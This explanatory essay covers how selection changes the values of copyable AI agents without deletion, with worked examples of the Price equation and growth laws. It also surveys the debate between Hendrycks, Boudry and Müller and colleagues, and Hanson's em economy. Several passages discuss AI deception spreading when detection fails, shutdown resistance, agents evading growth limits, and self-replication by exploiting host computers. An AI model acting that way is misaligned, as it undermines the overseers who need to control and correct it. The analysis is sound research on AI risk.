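# Selection on values among copyable AI agents when no agent is deleted

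## How the mix of values can change when no agent is deleted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, placing orders and handing work to other agents. It consists of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the instructions and tools attached to them. Whoever holds the weights can copy them exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Agents behave differently if they have different weights, or if they share weights but have different system prompts (the standing written instructions that shape a model's behaviour in a deployment). If one agent's actions consistently favour outcomes or ways of acting that another's do not, the two agents have different values, regardless of how they describe themselves.

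Selection changes the mix of values in a population when agents that hold one value multiply faster than agents that hold another. This can happen even if no agent is deleted. A company could keep every agent it ever built running and find some years later that agents with a single disposition did nearly all the work. This kind of shift is called selection without elimination, because every type remains while its share of the population changes. It differs from the animal examples that most people learn first, in which the losers die.

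### Copies, compute and deployment

Growth can come through more copies, more compute or wider deployment. The most obvious is more copies, as when a firm that likes how one coding agent behaves runs five hundred instances of it instead of fifty. Compute, the computing power on which agents run and train, can rise while the number of copies stays the same, because each copy gets more time to reason, more attempts at each task or another round of training. Deployment, meaning use in the world, grows when a phone maker sets one assistant as the default and millions of conversations move to it, regardless of any change in copies or compute.

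Running copies, compute and real-world use usually rise and fall together, since more use requires more copies, and more copies require more chips. When they don't, how common a value is depends on which of the three is measured. Suppose ten copies of one agent run on a hundred chips each, while a thousand copies of another run on one chip each. The ten make up about 1% of the copies but use half of the compute. A value's share therefore has to be given as a share of running copies, compute or real-world use.

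Biologists call the factor by which a type grows in one period its fitness. The term can be used for agents too, and it doesn't imply merit. A type of agent that goes from 100 copies to 110 in a month has a fitness of 1.1 for that month, whether it grew because of good work, clever marketing or an administrator's mistake. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), which is mainly about AIs that design their successors, defines fitness as the amount of computing resource that people choose to allocate to a program's descendants. Under that definition, human choices affect a program's fitness as climate and predators affect an animal's.

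### What selection requires

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction, or differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population will evolve while these principles hold.

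Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not include death. Differences in survival can make variants increase at different rates, but differences in reproduction can do that alone. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. Neither starves or crowds the other, but if one strain divides faster, its proportion rises, and Lewontin counts this as natural selection. Darwin came to the idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation, which helps explain why scarcity is so prominent in the usual account, but selection can happen without it. It can also happen without genes. Lewontin requires only a correlation between parent and offspring and accepts culture as a source of it, so copying a file can supply it too.

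In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) tested such summaries against awkward cases. In one, every individual splits into two offspring of its own type, but individuals of type A split sooner than those of type B. Counting offspring shows no difference between the types, since every individual leaves exactly two, but A multiplies faster. If A takes one day to split and B takes two, A grows by a factor of 2 a day and B by about 1.41, so after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32. Godfrey-Smith regards this as clearly a case of evolution by natural selection, so on this view death is not necessary. In another case, no individual reproduces, and disease kills more Bs than As. The mix changes there too, but Godfrey-Smith largely sides with those who deny that culling alone amounts to the full process.

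Godfrey-Smith also relaxes the demand for heredity. Lewontin's 1970 formulation requires fitness to be heritable, but a heritable trait is enough. If tall people have more children in this generation and height runs in families, average height rises, even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. A fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on new material, can therefore carry a value forward even though its weights have changed. The theory applies equally to "natural" and "artificial" selection, since preference and choice play a part in many ordinary biological cases.

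*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, a paper on laboratory molecules that copy themselves, uses a stricter definition, reserving selection "in the Darwinian sense" for cases where the weaker replicators go extinct. By that definition, a population that keeps all its agents never undergoes Darwinian selection, however uneven its mix of values becomes. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because each type's share of the population is calculated the same way under either definition. But the stricter definition does separate cases where a losing type still exists and could recover from cases where it is gone.

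Variation is easy to find among AI agents, and copying gives near-perfect heredity as long as nobody alters the weights or the prompt. But researchers have to show, for each population, that agents' values affect how fast their numbers grow. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats small language models as laboratory organisms. Its results about competition between model lineages (a lineage is an agent with all its copies and modified descendants) rest on explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection.

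### Two types over ten years

Suppose two types of agent, A and B, have 1,000 running copies each and differ in one value. Because of that difference, their operators increase the number of A copies by 10% a month and the number of B copies by 5%, without stopping or deleting any.

| Month | Copies of A | Copies of B | B's share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 12 | 3,138 | 1,796 | 36.4% |
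| 24 | 9,850 | 3,225 | 24.7% |
| 60 | 304,482 | 18,679 | 5.8% |
| 120 | 92.7 million | 348,912 | 0.4% |

After sixty months, B has grown about 19-fold but makes up only about 6% of the population. Each month the ratio of B to A is multiplied by 1.05/1.10, so it halves roughly every fifteen months for as long as the two growth rates last.

The number of type B agents thus rises while their share falls. A customer who wants one has more to choose from every month. But the character of a market, an office or an online forum where agents of both types act together depends on each type's share, so type B becomes barely noticeable there.

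### The Price equation

A formula named after George Price, who worked on it around 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait over one period into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. In the form that Harris derives, with slightly simpler symbols, it is:

**change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x\*(z′ − z)**

The trait z is a number for each type. Here it is 1 for agents with A's value and 0 for agents with B's, so the average, z̄, is A's share. A type's fitness is f and the population's average fitness is f̄, so f/f̄ measures how fast the type grows relative to the whole population. The selection term uses the covariance, Cov, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when types with more of the trait grow faster than average. In the transmission term, z′ is the average trait among a type's descendants, so z′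 − z is the change in that type's trait from one period to the next. The weight x\* is the type's share after growth, and Σ means a sum over all types.

For the first month of the example, f is 1.10 for A and 1.05 for B, and f̄ is 1.075. The average of f/f̄ times z is one half of 1.10/1.075, or 0.5116. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 times 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.0116. The copies are faithful, so the transmission term is zero, and A's share rises by about 1.2 percentage points. A direct count gives the same share, since 1,100 of the 2,150 copies, or 51.16%, are A's.

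Suppose that 1% of A's copies lose the value each month, perhaps because customers overwrite the system prompt that carried it, and then behave like B. For A, z′ falls to 0.99, and the transmission term becomes 0.5116 × −0.01, which lowers A's share by about half a percentage point. A's share still rises, but by 0.65 points instead of 1.16. If the monthly loss reached about 2.3%, the two terms would cancel and the share would stay at one half, even though A's copies would still multiply faster than B's. Transmission can also change the mix without selection, as when a developer shifts the average value by retraining every agent in the same direction.

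The trait can be fitness itself. If transmission is faithful, the equation then reduces to a version of the theorem Ronald Fisher published in 1930, in which average fitness rises each period by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example, the population's growth rate rises from 7.5% in the first month to 7.56% in the next and gradually approaches 10%. Agents seem to be getting better at winning copies to an observer who sees only the totals, though no agent has changed.

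### How the growth law affects the outcome

So far we have assumed that each existing copy leads to new copies at a constant rate, which makes growth exponential. Other patterns of growth produce different populations. The classic work on them comes from research on the origin of life. In *From Replicators to Reproducers*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997) argued that the first molecules to serve as templates for their own copying must have increased more slowly than exponentially, because a strand tends to stick to its copy and a stuck pair cannot act as a template. The population would then have been varied, with no single type taking over.

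Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, write the pair's growth law as dx/dt = kx^q, where x is the amount of a type, k is its rate constant, and q sets how strongly growth depends on the amount already present. They call the regime survival of the fittest when q = 1, "survival of everybody" when q < 1, and "survival of the common" when q > 1. The table gives the long-run outcome when A's rate constant is twice B's.

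| Growth law | New copies per month in proportion to | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Constant increments (q = 0) | nothing; a fixed number | A two thirds, B one third |
| Parabolic (q = ½) | the square root of the number present | A 80%, B 20% |
| Exponential (q = 1) | the number present | B's share tends to zero |
| Hyperbolic (q = 2) | the square of the number present | A or B, depending on the start |

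With constant increments, an administrator might add ten copies of A and five of B every month, however many already exist. If each starts with 100 copies, there are 700 copies of A and 400 of B after sixty months. A's share rises towards two thirds but never passes it, because the number of copies of A added each month doesn't increase as A becomes more numerous.

Under parabolic growth, the square root of each type's number rises linearly, so the ratio between two types eventually depends only on their rate constants, not on their starting numbers. More generally, the final ratio is the ratio of the rate constants raised to the power 1/(1 − q). If one type's rate constant is twice the other's, the final ratio is 2 at q = 0, 4 at q = ½ (parabolic growth) and 1,024 at q = 0.9. Karev and Koonin show that every type keeps a share above zero for any q below 1, even if the total population stays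 fixed, but that share can be very small when growth is close to exponential.

Under hyperbolic growth, an early lead is an advantage. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, give the time at which a hyperbolic grower's number would become infinite as one divided by the product of its rate constant and its starting number. No real population becomes infinite, but the formula shows that a type with twice the starting number can match a type with twice the rate constant. Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, analyze competition between types in a population of fixed size. If type A's rate constant is double type B's, A wins from any starting share above one third and loses from any share below it. They call the outcome a "once-forever" decision because a few newcomers,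 however much better, cannot displace a type that has filled the population.

Agents could fall under any of these laws. If a company splits a fixed annual budget two to one between two types of agent, each type grows by a constant amount each year. If each copy's earnings pay for further copies, growth is exponential for as long as the earnings hold up. A service that becomes more useful to each user as others join tends towards hyperbolic growth. The exponent has to be measured, and it matters at least as much as the gap between the types' rates.

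The mix of values also depends on what slows growth. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) compares types that each inhibit only themselves with types that all inhibit one another equally. In the first case, a rare type is inhibited less than a common one and gains on it, so both persist. In the second, rarity brings no relative advantage, and the fitter type still outcompetes the other, only more slowly. An agent limits its own growth when it runs out of customers who want its particular manner. A worldwide shortage of chips limits all agents together, so it doesn't protect a minority value.

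Recent work suggests that "survival of everybody" is less general than it sounds. In the simple formula, growth per copy becomes infinite as a type becomes rare, so no type can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled the pairing of strands explicitly and found definite limits on how many types can coexist. When they added a single exponentially growing type to a community of self-limiting types, it accounted for every further increase in the total, while the others stayed at their old concentrations. This could happen even if its copying rate was lower than theirs. In a fluctuating environment, the others might then die out by chance. But *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, which covers chance effects in finite populations, reports that large populations and small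 differences in replication rate let the vast majority of types persist. These results concern RNA-like molecules, but their structure carries over to agents. In particular, one type that doesn't limit its own growth can take all the new capacity in a population where every other type is self-limiting.

### Limited compute, storage and deletion

In the example of A and B, both types can grow without limit. Suppose instead that the operators have compute for exactly 2,000 running copies and divide it between A and B each month according to the same relative growth. The shares follow the same path as before, because they depend only on how fast one type grows relative to the other. B again holds 5.8% after sixty months, but that is 116 copies, down from 1,000, and the operators have had to switch off the rest. After 164 months B's allotment falls below a single copy, and the operators have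 to round it to one or zero. Without the limit, B has the same share at that date but about three million copies.

Real stocks of compute grow, so they fall somewhere between these two situations. Once A makes up nearly everything, B's share shrinks by about 4.5% a month, so the total must grow by about 4.8% a month to keep the number of B's copies steady. If the total grows more slowly, that number falls too. Switching off one copy does not eliminate an agent while other copies run. With a fixed stock, B is eliminated only when its last copy stops for good, and reserving one two-thousandth of the compute for a single copy of B would prevent this.

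Weights can also be stored without being run, as when a developer retires a model but keeps the file. The type's share of copies, compute and use is then zero, and its values have no influence on what the population does. But the type can be brought back with only a decision and a file transfer, unless every copy of the weights has been deleted. The Price equation does not distinguish storage from deletion, because it covers one period at a time and the type's fitness is zero in both cases.

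Which type copies itself faster can depend on the environment. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA that copies itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Similarly, a value whose share of the agents shrinks under today's customers might keep its share under tomorrow's, provided that a copy of an agent with that value still exists.

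### Drift, frequency dependence and correlated traits

Shares also change by chance, which biologists call drift. In the fixed-size populations that Mariano and Fontanari simulated, two equally fit types replaced each other at random until only one remained, and each type's chance of being that one equalled its starting share. This outcome depends on replacement. If nobody removes copies and every new copy descends from an existing one picked at random, the shares fluctuate early and then settle, because each new copy is a smaller fraction of the total. If each type starts with 1,000 copies, its final share will usually be within about two percentage points of one half, but if each starts with one copy, every final share is equally likely. A value that started with very few copies may therefore have become common by chance alone.

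Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's growth depends on how common it already is. Parabolic growth favours rare types, and hyperbolic growth favours common ones. Lewontin notes that among organisms with a single set of genes, which have one parent as copied software does, a stable mixture requires frequency dependence. One of Lewontin's examples of such a mixture is a bread mould whose cells hold two kinds of defective nuclei. Because each kind supplies the enzyme that the other lacks, their proportions settle at a characteristic ratio. Agents with different values might settle into a mixture for the same reason if each caught mistakes that the others missed.

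A value can also spread because agents that hold it are more likely to have another trait that gets them copied. Suppose half of all agents are skilled programmers, whose numbers grow by 10% a month, while the numbers of the unskilled half grow by 5%. If 60% of the skilled agents and 40% of the unskilled ones have a taste for flattery, the share of all agents with that taste rises from 50% towards 60%, even though no agent was copied because of it. The covariance in the Price equation includes this effect in the same way as it would a direct preference for flattery. In animals, sexual reproduction gradually breaks up such chance associations. Copying a model's weights copies all its traits together, so the association lasts until someone retrains the model.

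### Five questions for any case

Arguments, formal models, laboratory populations and real markets differ a good deal in which parts of this mechanism they contain, and five questions show how.

1. What does the copying reproduce? It may be whole sets of weights, a system prompt, or only a habit that one agent picks up from another.
2. Who or what allocates copies, compute and use? Customers, developers, the agents themselves and a rule in a simulation can each fill the role, and they need not want the same things.
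3. Do values pass to copies and successors, and how faithfully? Where they do not, unequal growth in one period leaves no lasting mark on the mix.
4. Which values gain share, and do they gain because of their own effects or because of something correlated with them?
5. Does the result depend on removing anything? If every agent had stayed in the population, would the shares still have moved, and by how much?

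## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs, and the reply that AIs are bred

The best-known argument that selection will shape what AIs value is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers might build altruistic agents, but others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The main reply, from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, is that people breed AIs to be docile, much as they breed dogs. Both sides often write as though the losers of the competition disappear, but only a few of their claims depend on this.

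### Competition, variation, copying and selfishness

In Hendrycks's account, the pressure falls first on people. AI labour is cheaper than human labour, so a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind one that hands them to AIs. Overseers check the AIs' work carefully at first, but checking costs money, so they stop after months in which nothing needs correcting. The instructions become vaguer and the AIs' powers wider, until an AI with a loosely worded business goal can access bank accounts, direct other AIs, and hire and fire staff. Armies face similar pressure from rival armies.

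Hendrycks expects many different AIs, since armies, companies and private users want different things and a group of specialists can outperform a uniform one. Selection also requires successful designs to influence later ones. He calls this retention, and it doesn't require reproduction. A developer who trains a new model from scratch still reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and a rival can imitate a successful AI without having its weights. In one of his examples, Internet Explorer lost users while Google Chrome gained them, and Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) says the strength of this selection depends on the amount of competition and variation, and he expects both to be high.

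The remaining premise is that selfish traits help an agent to spread. Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and more, so it should generally do better for its owner. Suppose each earns 100 a month, but once in twenty months the second finds an illegal shortcut worth another 40, which raises its average to 102. If discovery costs the owner 200 in fines and lost customers, the shortcut is profitable only while the chance of discovery is below one in five. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how well people detect violations, and selection for profit will also favour agents that hide them.

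An agent is "selfish" here if its behaviour increases its own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Hendrycks's examples are animals that don't plan these effects. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. Cuckoos leave their young for other birds to raise. In the same sense, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, adds the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control over how those AIs work inside.

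Such a broad definition makes the premise easier to accept and the conclusion less alarming. If most traits that help an AI to spread at somebody's expense count as selfish, selection favours selfishness almost by definition. A translation program that puts translators out of work would count as selfish, though it doesn't threaten anyone's control over it. To get from selfishness to loss of control, Hendrycks needs separate evidence that deception, power-seeking and self-preservation each help an agent to multiply.

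Evolution also produces cooperation, mostly where it benefits relatives or is reciprocated. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will hold between people and AIs that surpass them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) identifies another route to cooperation, in which behaviour that benefits humans is a hedge against risks that hit a whole lineage at once. The model assumes no concern for human welfare and no deliberate choice to cooperate. Selection depends on long-run compounded growth, and a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour can grow faster than either alone.

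In an invented example, good and bad years are equally common. Self-directed copies double in a good year and don't grow in a bad one, while aligned copies grow by 10% in a good year and 80% in a bad one. Over many years, a lineage using either behaviour alone grows by about 41% a year on average. A lineage that starts every year with half its copies doing each grows by 55% in good years and 40% in bad ones, or about 47% a year on average. No copy disappears in any year, so the hedge works without elimination. But in the model, selection favours no alignment at all if the aligned behaviour is too poorly targeted.

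### AIs as domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They draw on later work by Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy and how far their success depends on their own features. Most animal populations sit near the centre of this space, but Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development sits towards the margins. Engineers make large changes, whereas biological evolution proceeds in small steps. Companies borrow one another's improvements, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people choose the changes and predict some of their effects.

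One of their marginal cases is growth that depends on fitness but involves no clear reproduction, as when one empire expands faster than another. An agent grows this way when its operator gives it more chips without making new copies of it. Some selection without elimination is therefore far from their standard examples of Darwinian evolution. This affects which kinds of adaptation they would expect to accumulate, but the agent's share of compute can still rise.

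Those who reply that AIs are bred care most about the distinction between selection guided by people and blind selection. In guided selection a trait spreads because someone wants it, while in blind selection whatever multiplies best becomes common without anyone choosing it. An essay at Human Progress gives the biological test that an animal is domestic if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated. Dogs became gentle with people because breeders put down aggressive ones or at least didn't let them breed. Breeders have also selected for aggression towards other animals, as with pit bulls and rottweilers.

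Boudry and Friederich deny that fierce competition among AI companies leads to selfish AIs. A company under pressure still chooses what to build, and if its customers want obedient AIs, competition will make it build more obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs went feral and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those that best resist being switched off, and the danger would be grave.

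Domestication can also spread unwelcome values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI for usefulness and submissiveness, and holds that this leads to sycophancy. It warns that a sycophantic AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point. He lists being useful and merely appearing useful as separate traits, either of which can get a product adopted. Users who cannot tell them apart will spread both.

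### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry (a co-author of *From Replicators to Reproducers*) and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

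In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the paper, Boudry treats the two scenarios as equivalent to domestication and ferality. Boudry's example of an ecosystem, taken from the paper, is Tierra, a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there, and then parasites of the parasites. The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to such conditions. Müller and colleagues place some recent techniques near the border, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves. Boudry replies that its human designers still set the tests that determine which agents have offspring.

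The paper also disputes the analogy with farm animals. According to the summary in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers bred for traits that had no effect on their control over the animals' reproduction. Developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which may let the AIs deceive people and escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than the best human players without making them any harder to control. This example refutes the view that greater ability always brings a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and manage accounts, because neither skill helps a chess engine play, and its designers never selected it for skill in dealing with people.

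Another objection concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify such a model cheaply, so no central breeder decides what spreads. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry thinks it looks like the ordinary history of domestication, in which thousands of farmers and dog owners made separate and often unconscious choices. These people wanted different things, so dogs diverged into many breeds. Boudry suggests that a variety of selectors also makes AIs less likely to converge on one selfish type.

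Boudry's point holds only if the selectors grow at similar rates. Suppose ten companies each run 100 agents. Nine choose docile agents and expand by 3% a month, while the tenth chooses agents that cut corners, earns more and expands by 10%. After five years, the tenth company's agents have gone from 10% of all copies to 85%. People made every decision to copy and deleted no agents, but nobody chose the overall mix. If cutting corners drove customers away, the other nine would have the advantage. The comparison with dog breeding doesn't answer the part of Hendrycks's argument that applies when a company's choice of agents affects how fast it expands.

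Müller and colleagues also note that selection acts at several stages of a model's life. A developer may favour docility, but a platform that deploys the model may favour whatever keeps users engaged, and an attacker may favour skill at hacking. Later stages can bring back traits that earlier ones bred out. Boudry accepts this account but classes it as breeding. On this view, an attacker who wants an offensive tool is a breeder with bad aims, much like a tobacco company that designs a cigarette to be addictive, and the harm comes from human intentions. The distinction helps to decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't change the mix of values, because the copies an attacker makes add to the population under either description.

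### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent PNAS a condensed version of these criticisms, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) published a short answer there on 2 July. *Reply to Boudry* begins with the precautionary principle. Its authors argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and cites the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. Boudry is more open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubts that technical AI experts are the right authorities on whether a machine can have drives. This part of the exchange concerns how to act under uncertainty and doesn't bear on which values will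 spread.

Müller and colleagues argue that evaluators of increasingly complex AIs will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a farmer judges a cow, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry thinks this is probably true and "not without risk", but points out that dog breeders worked that way for millennia. However, a rare defect that a breeder misses affects one dog and perhaps its puppies, whereas a model may be copied a million times. If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A million copies that then do one task each will produce about a hundred disasters.

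They disagree more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues hold that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. An AI with that leverage, they argue, could gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, which would make an ecosystem possible. Boudry replies that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to have something at stake. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps spread the moth's genes, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. On this view, what looks like deception in a language model is an imitation of the people who wrote its training text.

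That account is fair for a single running copy but fits a lineage less well. When a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one that testers rate highest, the number of copies of each version depends on those ratings. If one version overstates its success and testers believe it, that version spreads, wherever the habit came from. Boudry argues in an earlier essay that deception lowers fitness, because laboratories that find deceptive behaviour retrain the model and select against it in later releases. But laboratories can retrain only against what they find, so whether deception spreads under human selection depends on the rate of detection, and neither side of the exchange gives a figure for that rate.

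Müller and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that the threat is near. In some, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in others they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. In reply, Boudry doesn't dispute the experiments and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry had already called it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The two sides largely agree about the mechanism but differ about timing and severity.

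The original paper asked whether AI was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with an immensely long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues answer that they meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anybody could have mapped all those routes in advance. In another letter in the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

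### Which claims need elimination

Hendrycks takes his formal conditions for natural selection from Lewontin, and they don't include death, although he also writes of designs that spread while others perish. Variation, retention and competition between firms can all occur when no agent is deleted. Weak constraints can still give an agent an advantage, since a firm that earns more can add copies of its agent without switching off any others.

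His claim about self-preservation is different, because resisting shutdown helps an agent only if somebody might otherwise shut it down. If operators keep every copy running, agents that would resist and agents that wouldn't end up equally numerous. The trait regains its advantage if operators retire models to storage. In a population that loses nobody, an agent can't gain on its rivals the way the lion does, but it can still do so the way the cuckoo does, by diverting to itself compute that its operators meant for others.

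Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for agents that resist control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Antibiotics do this by removing susceptible bacteria, but a limit on growth can also select for resistance without removing any agent. Suppose a rule limits agents to 2% growth in number a month, but one agent in a thousand evades it and multiplies at 10% a month. If copies behave like their originals, the evaders outnumber the rest after about 92 months, even though every agent that obeyed the rule is still running and the obedient population has grown about sixfold.

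Domestication doesn't require elimination either. Breeders can keep an aggressive dog alive without breeding from it, and a company can keep an unwanted agent at ten copies while making a million copies of another. This kind of control fails if the unwanted agent can copy itself, so a policy of keeping every agent makes control over copying more important. The policy also weakens the remedy Boudry relies on, in which a laboratory retrains a deceptive model and withdraws the original. If the laboratory keeps the original in service, deception becomes rare only once the corrected version greatly outnumbers it.

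In 2026 Ramsey and Tao argued that selfishness is not the source of the danger. Several of the cases above are consistent with that. A sycophantic assistant harms its users by giving them what they seem to want, and the attacker's hacking tool does what its owner asks. According to the HUN-REN Centre's summary, AIs and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert some of what people need to survive. This could happen even if no AI gained at another's expense, because growth alone would use up the resources.

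A breeder's aims do affect which values become more common, because a breeder can favour docility even when it brings no other advantage, and can notice a bad result and change the criterion. But breeders can select only for what they observe, and only among agents whose copying they control. For example, a company that tries to reward honest reports but cannot tell them from convincing false ones will make more copies of the agents that write either kind.

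## An economy of copied human minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered employers who choose among copies of people, rather than among machines as Boudry's breeders do. He supposed that computers become powerful enough to run a human mind before anyone knows how to program one from scratch. Engineers could then scan a brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a software model that responds as the original would. Hanson called such a model an upload, and in a later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), an em, short for emulation. Ems are hypothetical, and much of what Hanson predicts about them is guesswork. But his core argument applies ordinary labour economics to workers whom anyone with spare hardware can copy, and it is the earliest detailed account of how selection would act on such workers' values.

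### From one scan to most of the workforce

In Hanson's 1994 example, someone offers to pay to copy an uploaded contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even to a copy that starts life in debt for its own hardware. Lenders can therefore finance copies, which need no childhood or schooling before they start to repay.

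Each copy competes with all the other contract lawyers, so the wage falls. Suppose one uploaded lawyer agrees to be copied at any wage above 40 a day, while all the others want at least 60. At a wage of 100, they all agree to be copied. Below 60, only she does, and her copies multiply until the wage is close to 40. There are then more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their work, and her copies make up a large part of the profession. This happens even if she is no better at law than the others, because she agrees to be copied at lower wages.

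*The Age of Em* extends this to the whole economy. Once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other, according to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib. Extra pay for talent mostly disappears too, because employers can have as many copies of the best lawyer as of anyone else.

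Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. In the book's *Introduction*, the typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy doubles roughly every month, mainly because the number of ems grows. The era might last only a year or two in calendar time.

Some of this concentration would come from timing. Hanson noted in 1994 that early uploads could gain more experience and a proven record before later ones arrived, so copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. The values of those few dozen people would then become common partly because they were scanned first.

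### Dispositions that lead to more copies

A copy starts with all of its original's values, so Hanson considers inheritance among brain emulations (ems) much more reliable than between human parents and children. Ems that dislike having copies become a smaller part of the population. Ems that make copies just for company multiply for a while, but Hanson expects them to lose out later, since copies that earn less than they cost leave the lineage poorer. In the long run, selection favours ems that are willing to make a copy whenever it will earn more than it costs. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, adds that selection favours ems who regard a life without much leisure as worth living, because they will agree to more such lives. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, which would weaken these pressures.

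Devotion to work matters because wages are so close to costs. Hanson's ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. If twelve hours' pay just covers a day's hardware, an em that prefers to work eight hours earns two thirds of what it costs to run. Running more slowly doesn't help, because hardware costs and work done both fall in proportion to speed. The em has to draw on savings, find a sponsor or stop running, and nobody will lend it money to make a copy with the same tastes.

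Loyalty to one's copies makes credit easier to get. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to any upload whose family included a deliberate defaulter. A family whose members honour one another's debts could then finance more copies. In the book, clans are legally liable for what their members do, and members trust each other more than people today trust their relatives.

Hanson also expects ems to become relaxed about the end of a single copy. In the book, "spurs" do much of the work. These are copies that split off for a task of perhaps an hour and then end or retire to a far slower speed. An em will refuse to make spurs if it thinks of this as death, but will make them freely if it thinks of it as forgetting an afternoon. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The relaxed attitude also lets a lineage finance risky copies that will probably run out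 of money but might do very well.

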